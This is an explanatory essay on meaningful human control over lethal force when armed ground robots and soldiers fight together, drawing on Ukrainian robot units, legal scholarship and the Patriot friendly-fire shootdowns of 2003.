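# Human control over lethal force when armed robots and soldiers fight in the same unit

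## How robots join a unit and which decisions they can take over

An uncrewed ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked robot with nobody aboard, driven by a remote operator or by its own software. Some carry supplies and some carry machine guns. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have brought these vehicles to the front, and others have begun to copy them. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that many American models are more complicated than the cheap, expendable ones Ukraine buys. Soldiers and robots that carry out the same mission together form a mixed unit. The question in such units is how much of the decision to kill stays with the soldiers and commanders, and whether they can prevent malfunction, misjudgement and excessive force. Governments and campaigners usually discuss this as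 "meaningful human control", but they dispute exactly what the phrase means.

In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, soldiers already serving there took up strike and supply robots within an existing chain of command. According to MilitaryLand (2025), a website that tracks the structure of Ukraine's forces, the brigade's robot strike company, NC13, began as an ordinary assault platoon. The platoon moved into a drone company in June 2025 and started to work with ground robots. The site now lists NC13 in the size class of 80 to 250 personnel. Kyiv Post reports that the brigade's supply robots grew from a few vehicles in 2023 to a full support unit by late 2024.

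The robots mostly carry things. According to an officer in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, ground vehicles handle about 70% of the brigade's frontline supply. They also bring back the wounded (JoinUArmy, 2025), and one with a heavy machine gun has destroyed an armoured vehicle. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) adds scouting and mine laying. Ryan, a retired Australian general, also describes an early attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, in which dozens of ground vehicles and small aerial drones attacked Russian positions together. Some vehicles watched, some cleared mines and some fired machine guns, and all needed human operators.

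Robots also hold ground. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how a single vehicle with a 12.7 mm machine gun defended a road junction against repeated Russian assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called the defence "fully robotic". The vehicle did replace the infantry that the junction would otherwise have needed, but the term poorly describes the shooting, because aerial drones spotted the enemy's movement and passed targeting data to a remote operator.

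### The steps of one attack

When an armed robot attacks, people or software must detect an object, identify it, choose it as the target, approve the attack, fire, assess the result and, if necessary, stop. Different people, or software, can perform each step.

Headquarters go through a longer version of this. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's procedure in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Staff officers nominate candidate targets, test the intelligence on them, confirm that each is a lawful military objective and rank those that pass. Before firing, troops must still obtain positive identification by confirming, by eye or by sensor, that the object in front of them is the target the staff approved. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, NATO uses a faster, less formal procedure with the same kinds of check. A robot guarding a road junction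 will mostly meet unexpected targets.

Sari treats target selection as the gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates, and holds that a machine could in principle take over any of the activities involved. The division of labour for a ground robot looks roughly like this:

| Step | People who can do it | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A soldier beside the robot; a remote operator watching a screen | Scan camera, heat or radar data for objects |
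| Identify | The same people, if their view is good enough | Match the object against a stored target profile |
| Choose | Soldier, operator or commander | Rank candidates, or take whatever fits a category |
| Approve | Operator or commander, within their orders | Treat a match as permission |
| Fire | Usually the operator | Hold the aim and trigger the weapon |
| Assess | Soldier or operator, often through an aerial drone | Judge from sensor data whether the target is still a threat |
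| Stop | Anyone with authority, a working control and enough time | Shut down after a set time or outside a set area |

Software handles the detection and profile-matching steps well because they consist of sorting large amounts of sensor data. It is poorly suited to judging whether intelligence is credible, Sari observes, because that depends on assessments nobody has managed to reduce to a formula.

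Approval differs from the other decisions because a person can give it before the weapon finds a particular target. The Israeli Harpy, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks the source of any match without a person confirming the attack. In Sari's account, the match itself serves as validation and approval. At launch, a person approves attacks on a category of object within an area, but nobody assesses the particular radar that the weapon strikes.

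It also matters which human performs each step. A soldier beside the robot may see a raised hand or a familiar uniform, but may also be under fire. A commander knows the plan and the positions of neighbouring units but often sees least of the target. A remote operator sees what the cameras and screen show. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that all of such an operator's sensory contact with the machine passes through the interface. The operator also uses this interface to monitor the weapon, override it or switch it off.

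The stop step depends on a radio link, which jamming can cut. StrategyPage's *Ukraine Replacing Soldiers with Robots* (2026), a brief item on a military news site, reports that Ukrainian ground robots follow pre-programmed instructions when jammed. If the report is right, a vehicle that starts a mission under a person's control can finish it without any human control. The United Nations expert group on these weapons addressed this kind of problem in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft it has since replaced. The draft asked states to make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon can disable itself.

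### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role refer to a "loop", and they are easiest to understand through two of the steps, approving an attack and stopping it. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon goes from detection to firing by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, people can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is active.

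The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, searches for targets, fires and assesses the result without operator input during an engagement, but a supervisor can intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor of this kind. How much control this supervision gives depends on how many seconds the supervisor has between the weapon's choice of target and its firing, and calling a weapon "supervised" does not indicate how many there are.

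The term "human in the loop" also doesn't specify who or what carries out the earlier steps. In October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four ground robots across a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky, where they searched for, tracked and engaged simulated threats as a team. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, a human operator had to approve any engagement, so there was a human in the loop. But the operator was approving what the machines had found, and Sari warns that automation earlier in the process can reduce a person's decision to confirmation.

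Three kinds of machine get mixed up in discussions of armed robots. Under remote control, a person drives the vehicle, finds the target on a screen and pulls the trigger. With aided aiming, the person picks the target, and software tracks it and keeps the gun on it. An autonomous weapon, once active, can select targets (choose particular ones) and engage them (use force against them) without further human intervention. A robot that can drive itself is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. The vehicles in DARPA's *RACER finish line* crossed rough country with no human intervention, but the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes both self-navigation and locking on to a preset target. Puscas also does not consider a weapon autonomous as such if its software finds the target but a human decides whether to engage.

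Aided aiming is hard to distinguish from autonomy, and the difference depends on what exactly the human chose. If an operator marks one machine-gun nest and the robot keeps firing at it, the operator selected the target. But if the operator tells the robot to fire at any vehicle that enters a certain field, the operator selected only a category, and the robot will select the vehicle. Sari notes that one type of weapon can be either. A missile that locks on after launch is ordinarily an aiming aid, but it becomes autonomous if someone widens its settings to let it attack any member of a class of targets within a search area.

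Nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair of the expert group said that a target counts as a human choice if the attackers have identified a particular enemy formation, but not if the system decides what to hit within a class of targets. The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. On that reading, a robot that can fire unaided would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even if its unit always requires human approval.

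Mines are hard to classify in any such scheme. The ICRC regards them as crude autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. Sari replies that a mine does not compare or choose anything, and reports that many in the expert group exclude mines from the definition. Depending on the definition, a remotely driven robot that lays mines is therefore either wholly under human control or a means of planting weapons with no human in the loop.

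### The law and the orders that bind a unit

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whether people or machines carry out its steps. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Rules of engagement are an armed force's own orders about when, against whom and with how much force its members may act, and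 they are often stricter than the law.

These duties fall on people, but lawyers disagree about when people have to perform them if a machine will pick the individual target. The ICRC holds that commanders must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, for the whole area and period in which it is active. It concedes that they can do so only under strict limits on targets, place and time, and it considers the task difficult if not impossible where the targets are human beings, who may surrender or be wounded between activation and strike. Sari objects that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that person or object. This reading of the duty is persuasive, but it leaves open who verifies the target at that moment. If no human is still watching, software does part of the verifying.

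The form in which a unit receives its orders also affects which decisions a robot can take over. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) follow Australian doctrine in defining commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". It is the basis of mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its general philosophy of command. The superior states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to act as things change. A corporal ordered to hold a junction can see that firing on a family running across it serves no part of the purpose, whereas a robot has only the settings somebody gave it. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to the question of whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

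### Three questions to ask of any case

A useful description of human control identifies who decides and at which step. "A human is in the loop" could mean an operator who found, recognised and chose the target, or one who pressed a button beneath a picture that software had already marked as hostile.

A commander can sometimes prevent an error in the last seconds before firing, if someone has the right information, a working control and the time to use them. In other cases, the only chance comes hours or months earlier, in the choice of area, target category, software setting or training, and by the moment of firing no one in the unit can prevent the error.

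When an army says that a person approves every shot, it is describing a procedure. Testing whether that procedure gives the person real control requires recordings of what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide, or trials in which the machine is sometimes wrong and an observer counts how often operators catch the error.

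## What meaningful human control has been taken to require

Governments promised "human control" over weapons before anyone had settled what it involved. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said it would be "only a small technical step" to go from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor readings. The note added that such attacks could be entirely legal.

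Article 36, a British campaign group that takes its name from a treaty article on the legal review of new weapons, pointed out the mismatch and coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) starts from the observation that somebody sets the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control in that sense excludes nothing. The group asked for control over each individual attack, with three minimum conditions:

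- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why a specific object came up as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the attack.
- Action: a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the context and the effects. This is partly because the legal rule of proportionality gives no formula for when civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. The group objected to the ministry treating that judgement as a hard problem for software. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount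 to more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 presented it to the diplomats who negotiate limits on particular weapons and asked them at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks.

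*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its selection and engagement of targets, or over each attack, and much of the later disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

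### One robot on a platoon's flank

An invented case helps to compare the main accounts. A platoon halts for the night, and its leader places an uncrewed ground vehicle with a machine gun on the left flank, facing a strip of open ground. Once the leader switches it on, its software looks for people carrying rifles. When it finds one, the vehicle aims the gun, shows the picture on a soldier's tablet and counts down ten seconds. The gun then fires unless the soldier has pressed "stop", an arrangement that puts the human "on the loop".

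The robot fails Article 36's conditions because it starts the attack and the soldier can only prevent it. The army could reply that the leader performed the positive act by switching the robot on, and that the whole night's defence is a single attack. That stretches the idea of a single attack a long way, because an enemy patrol might cross the strip at one o'clock, a farmer with a shotgun at three and a lost soldier from the next platoon at five, and each would have to be judged separately. The army could easily change the software so that the gun waits for the soldier's approval, but the soldier would still need to know why the software had chosen that figure as a target.

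The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, co-founded by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, set a higher standard in 2014. It called for the commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area, to take an active mental part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and to be able to stop the attack quickly. The flank robot provides a way to stop the attack, but it almost certainly fails the awareness requirement, and ten seconds is little time to deliberate about killing someone.

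### Starting from the weapons armies already use

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argued that standards like these described a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. Soldiers have fought without a full view of the target area since at least the catapult, and they have never been able to call back a stone after throwing it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore looked at how people control existing weapons and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its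 use.

They illustrate the absence of control with a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but they think the pilot has control because the pilot uses that information to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

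The flank robot can pass this test. If the platoon leader knows that no civilians or friendly patrols will cross the strip, knows which objects the software mistakes for rifles, and has trained with the robot, the decision to switch it on is informed and conscious. The robot would fail if the leader knew only that it "covers the flank". Horowitz and Scharre do not require a way to abort an attack, so the robot could pass even without the stop button.

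Their own examples show difficulties with this verdict. They class supervised automatic defences of the Phalanx type, which at least 30 countries have, as being under human control. Those systems fire at incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. A missile cannot surrender, so the precedent is much weaker for a gun that fires at people.

The other difficulty is that Horowitz and Scharre leave open the level at which someone must have control. They ask whether, when a squad enters a building to kill enemy fighters, meaningful control lies with the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the local commander who authorises the mission, or each soldier who fires. They call all three decisions significant. With human soldiers the question hardly matters, because there is a person at every level. With the robot on the flank, there may be nobody at the lowest level if the soldier with the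 tablet looks away.

They also take no side on whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way to make sure armies obey existing law. In the second case, a robot that reliably made lawful attacks would raise no further objection. Article 36 would still prohibit it if no human had reasoned about each attack.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) uses the objections to autonomous weapons to derive three roles that a human must fill. As a "fail-safe actor", the human helps prevent a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive damage. As an "accountability attractor", the human secures the legal conditions for holding someone responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human, rather than a machine, makes the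 decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy combatants.

They then test three simple policies against these roles and find each inadequate. An army can limit a weapon to certain targets, a certain area and a certain period and let it operate unsupervised within those limits, but civilians may enter the area. It can forbid all autonomy in choosing and attacking targets, but this would rule out autonomous missile defences that few people object to. Or it can give a supervisor a veto, but as weapons get faster, the supervisor will have less time to use it. A veto alone also encourages automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

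Their alternative uses a scale of five levels, which they adapt from Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks within limits that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

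Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions through rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. In *Filling the Empty Box*, an earlier version of the proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea. In such a place, with no civilians present, they would accept level 3 but no less human control than that, because someone has to be able to see whether the person targeted is wounded or surrendering.

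The flank robot works at level 4, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider only for defensive weapons that fire at objects. It therefore fails, and extending the countdown to sixty seconds would not help, because a person would still have only a veto. If the platoon set the same vehicle to shoot down only incoming drones, it might qualify for an exception. Of the main accounts, only this one makes the verdict depend so directly on the target, which seems right for a weapon in an infantry unit. The scheme's weakness is that states have not agreed on a list of exceptions. Until they do, the strict default would also apply to the ship defences it is meant to exempt.

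### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018, and later writers have applied it well beyond weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out the test's two conditions and tries to turn them into guidance for designers. Under the tracking condition, a system of people and machines should respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for them.

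The tracking condition applies to the soldier and the robot together, so a stop button is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Suppose that four seconds into the countdown, the figure on the strip drops the rifle and raises both hands, which is a reason to hold fire. If the software loses its match and lowers the gun, or if the soldier sees the hands and presses "stop", the system has responded to that reason. If the software still classes the figure as armed and the soldier is busy bandaging someone, it has not. Whether the same robot meets the condition can therefore depend on which soldier is at the tablet.

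Tracing raises a different problem for the platoon. Its leader knows the ground and the orders, but may not know that the software confuses spades with rifles at dusk. An engineer at the manufacturer knows this, but not that farmers use a path across the strip. Neither knows enough to answer for the shot. To satisfy the condition, the army would have to make sure one person knows all of this before the robot goes out.

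The two conditions are useful for showing why control failed in a given case. They are less useful for approving a weapon in advance, because every soldier eventually misses something and the conditions do not specify how reliably the system must respond.

### The elements that recur

*Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), a study at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compared definitions from governments, campaigners and the Red Cross. It found seven recurring elements: control of the context, understanding of the weapon, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability, and ethical considerations.

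Hepworth and colleagues, who would themselves replace control with command, draw on this study and on a separate 2019 paper by Merel Ekelhof to name four common elements:

- Operators have enough training and experience, and the system gives them clear and reliable information.
- They can change the weapon's settings, switch it off or prevent a particular attack, with enough time to understand what they see and decide.
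- Good design and extensive testing make the weapon predictable and reliable.
- A framework of accountability covers the weapon's whole life, from design to retirement.

For the flank robot, most of this depends on work the army does long before the platoon leaves its base. The ten seconds affect only the soldier's power to intervene. If the soldier needs four seconds to pick up the tablet and three to make out the figure, three remain for the decision. If two figures appear together, the soldier has to judge both in the same ten seconds.

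Musco Eklund's comparison also shows that people who agree on an element of control may disagree about what it requires. Article 36 wrote of "timely" intervention, while the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of experts, wanted humans to be able to intervene at any time. By the panel's standard, the soldier must also be able to stop a burst that has already begun, and the radio link must hold all night. Sweden objected that requiring constant control would rule out weapons that few people consider controversial. One example is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions over a chosen area. Nobody can call the submunitions back, and each one explodes if its sensor finds a match for the target profile and otherwise destroys itself.

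Two changes to the flank robot make the differences between the accounts plainer:

| Account | The soldier must approve each target that the software proposes | Nobody can stop the robot, but it runs for only one hour over a strip closed to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if the soldier knows enough about the target and why the software chose it | Fails, because no human starts each attack |
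| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the soldier's decision is informed and the testing and training are sound | Can pass, if the leader knew enough when switching it on |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails by default; could pass as an agreed exception on ground without civilians | Fails, unless the limits are so tight that every targeting decision reliably traces back to a person |
| Tracking and tracing | Depends on whether the soldier refuses when there is reason to | Fails if someone surrenders and the software does not react |
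| The four recurring elements | Passes if the soldier has time to understand the picture, and the testing, training and accountability are in place | Fails, because nobody can intervene |

Requiring human approval would satisfy most of these authors, but not Amoroso and Tamburrini, who expect a person who only accepts or rejects the machine's suggestions to defer to it. Experiments could test whether people do this.

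### Is the phrase too vague to test?

Some of the people who did the most to develop the concept have criticized it as vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that people would just argue about the word "meaningful". Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want it in a treaty, called it "little more than an empty box" in 2019. In 2020, Musco Eklund concluded that it was still too poorly defined to support any regulation.

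*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) surveyed official statements and academic papers from 2013 to 2021, found the same lack of clarity, and proposed a framework of five core elements. There are now lists of three, four, five and seven elements, which is further evidence of that lack of clarity.

Scoring control numerically has not solved the problem. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score that assigns 0.30 to the ability to override the weapon, 0.25 each to understanding it and predicting its actions, and 0.10 each to time to intervene and auditing decisions afterwards. The weights are illustrative, and the paper reports finding no published study that measured such weights. If the score is a plain sum with a maximum of 1, a weapon with a perfect override and no time to use it could still score 0.9. Adding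 the two factors gives the wrong answer because an override is useless without time to use it.

"Meaningful human control" becomes less vague when people specify, as Schraagen suggests in *Bounded Autonomy*, what the control is over, who has it and what it is for. On the flank, Article 36 is asking about the soldier's control over a shot, while Horowitz and Scharre may accept the leader's control over the mission as enough. These positions concern different decisions by different people, though they can look like competing measures of the same thing.

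The main reply to the objection is that no single threshold could exist, because control is a relation between people, a machine and a setting. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and machines and belongs to neither alone. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, similarly proposes several kinds of limit, including on target types and the environment of use, to compensate for a weapon's unpredictability.

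No single number of seconds would suit the flank robot in every setting. Ten seconds may be plenty in daylight on a bare plain, when one figure is approaching on foot and the soldier at the tablet is rested, but it may be useless at dusk on the edge of a village.

This defeats the demand for one universal threshold, but it also lets armies evade the requirement, since a commander can always claim that the control was enough for the circumstances. Schraagen's position comes close to allowing this. He argues that people control a weapon through the limits they set before activation, even if it then selects targets by itself. The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that having control before activation does not show that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen answers that if the weapon departs from what people intended, somebody tested it badly. On the flank, Eggert's argument is stronger.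 If an enemy soldier surrenders during the countdown, shooting him is wrong even if the software does exactly what it did in every test.

Schraagen cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that too demanding a definition of meaningful human control could rule out precision-guided weapons and so increase civilian deaths. He also cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who would replace human control with certification for moving and unexpected targets. Certification would require rigorous trials proving that the weapon does better than humans in similar circumstances. These trials would measure the robot's accuracy, but soldiers in the platoon may still be unable to stop a very accurate robot.

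An army could test a soldier's control over the robot by counting how many of its wrong shots the soldier stops, but nobody has proposed what proportion would be enough. Even if soldiers stopped nine wrong shots out of ten, Article 36 would still object that the robot had started the attack, and Horowitz and Scharre would look at what the leader knew beforehand.

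## Air-defence weapons that killed the wrong people: Patriot, Oerlikon and Aegis

Air-defence crews have done much the same job as the soldier with the tablet since the 1980s. They operate weapons that can track and classify a target and, in some modes, fire at it, and they must catch the weapons' mistakes. Some crews failed, and official inquiries recorded what those crews saw and how long they had to decide. Engineers wrote the weapons' rules for classifying targets decades ago for aircraft and missiles, not people on foot. The accidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a modern robot will err, but better evidence of how people supervise a weapon that is usually right.

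An accident with such a weapon can begin with a malfunction, when a part breaks or a sensor produces a false signal. It can also begin with a machine misjudgement, when everything works as built but the software's rules misclassify an object. Or a person can misjudge, by misreading good information or giving an order without knowing what it will set off. These causes need different remedies, such as a stronger pin where a part broke and better training where the crew misjudged.

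### The Tornado

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots at aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with it on and off from the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of its accidents in Iraq. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the operator only supervises (a human "on the loop"). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

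In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

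The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to answer identification signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet beginning its descent fitted them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This was a machine misjudgement, since the radar was tracking a real object and the software applied its rules as written.

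An electronic check called "identification friend or foe" should have caught the error. A ground station sends a signal and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded these into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, using the word to mean a battery working on its own, not software that decides alone.

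The ministry estimates that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. The two figures may measure different intervals. The one-minute figure is probably more reliable, because the RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses of both countries.

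By that figure, the crew had time to make a better decision. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

A rule requiring human approval would not by itself have saved the aircraft, because by the ministry's account people decided to fire. A stop control would not have helped a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them. Requiring approval from battalion headquarters might have helped, since officers there had better links to the rest of the air defence, but a real anti-radiation missile would have hit before their answer reached the crew.

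The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. The British board also named the transponder, but it listed the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as contributing factors too. The remedies Britain could order itself mostly concerned its own aircraft: a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

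### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, which let the commanders check each target a second time.

The safeguard failed on 2 April 2003, when a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Because the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker, which starts working as it nears the target, found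 White's aircraft instead.

Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different sequence of events. One battery took White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, where operators marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain how anyone mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley's false track would explain it, but it would also mean that the radar had not been following the jet at all.

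A required approval might have saved White, depending on which account is right. In Hawley's account, the tactical director had not yet decided to fire, so requiring separate approval for the shot would have given the director a few more seconds and a chance to refuse. In Central Command's account, the operators at three sites had already convinced one another and would presumably have approved the shot. The standby order was a kind of required approval, but it failed because the person who lifted it either did not know or did not remember that lifting it meant firing.

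The system in this case had a working stop control. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley considers the board's judgement hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command disciplined nobody, although its inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

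The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This is about as strict as an approval requirement can be. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm that time.

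### Why the crews trusted the machine

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a share of 18%.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at how many chances there had been to make a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot fire units, and the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. The two wrong shots come to only about one for every 20,000 flights, but real targets were so rare that these shots made up almost a fifth of all engagements. A robot guarding a path would have the same problem if its own platoon and the local farmers used the path every day and the enemy came once a month.

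The board rated the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships shared much less information than commanders tended to assume. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

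Hawley traces the crews' trust to decisions that others made years earlier. Engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among all kinds of air traffic. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the Army advised leaving the automatic mode off. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. He warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, and in 2004 one of the Army's own investigators told him he had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

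Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training did not cover this. The Army also cut the training and put less experienced soldiers into the crews. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had weakened. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training by "rote drills" and judged the Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

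Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that people are very poor at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them. They lose track of the situation, and when something goes wrong they don't have time to work out what is happening. They also stop checking a system that has been right for a long time, a tendency called automation bias that psychologists have also measured in controlled experiments.

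American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" throughout this period. Nobody defined the requirement clearly, and in Hawley's experience developers and users considered it met with "a warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon. This is a serious problem for any definition of human control based only on the weapon's selected mode.

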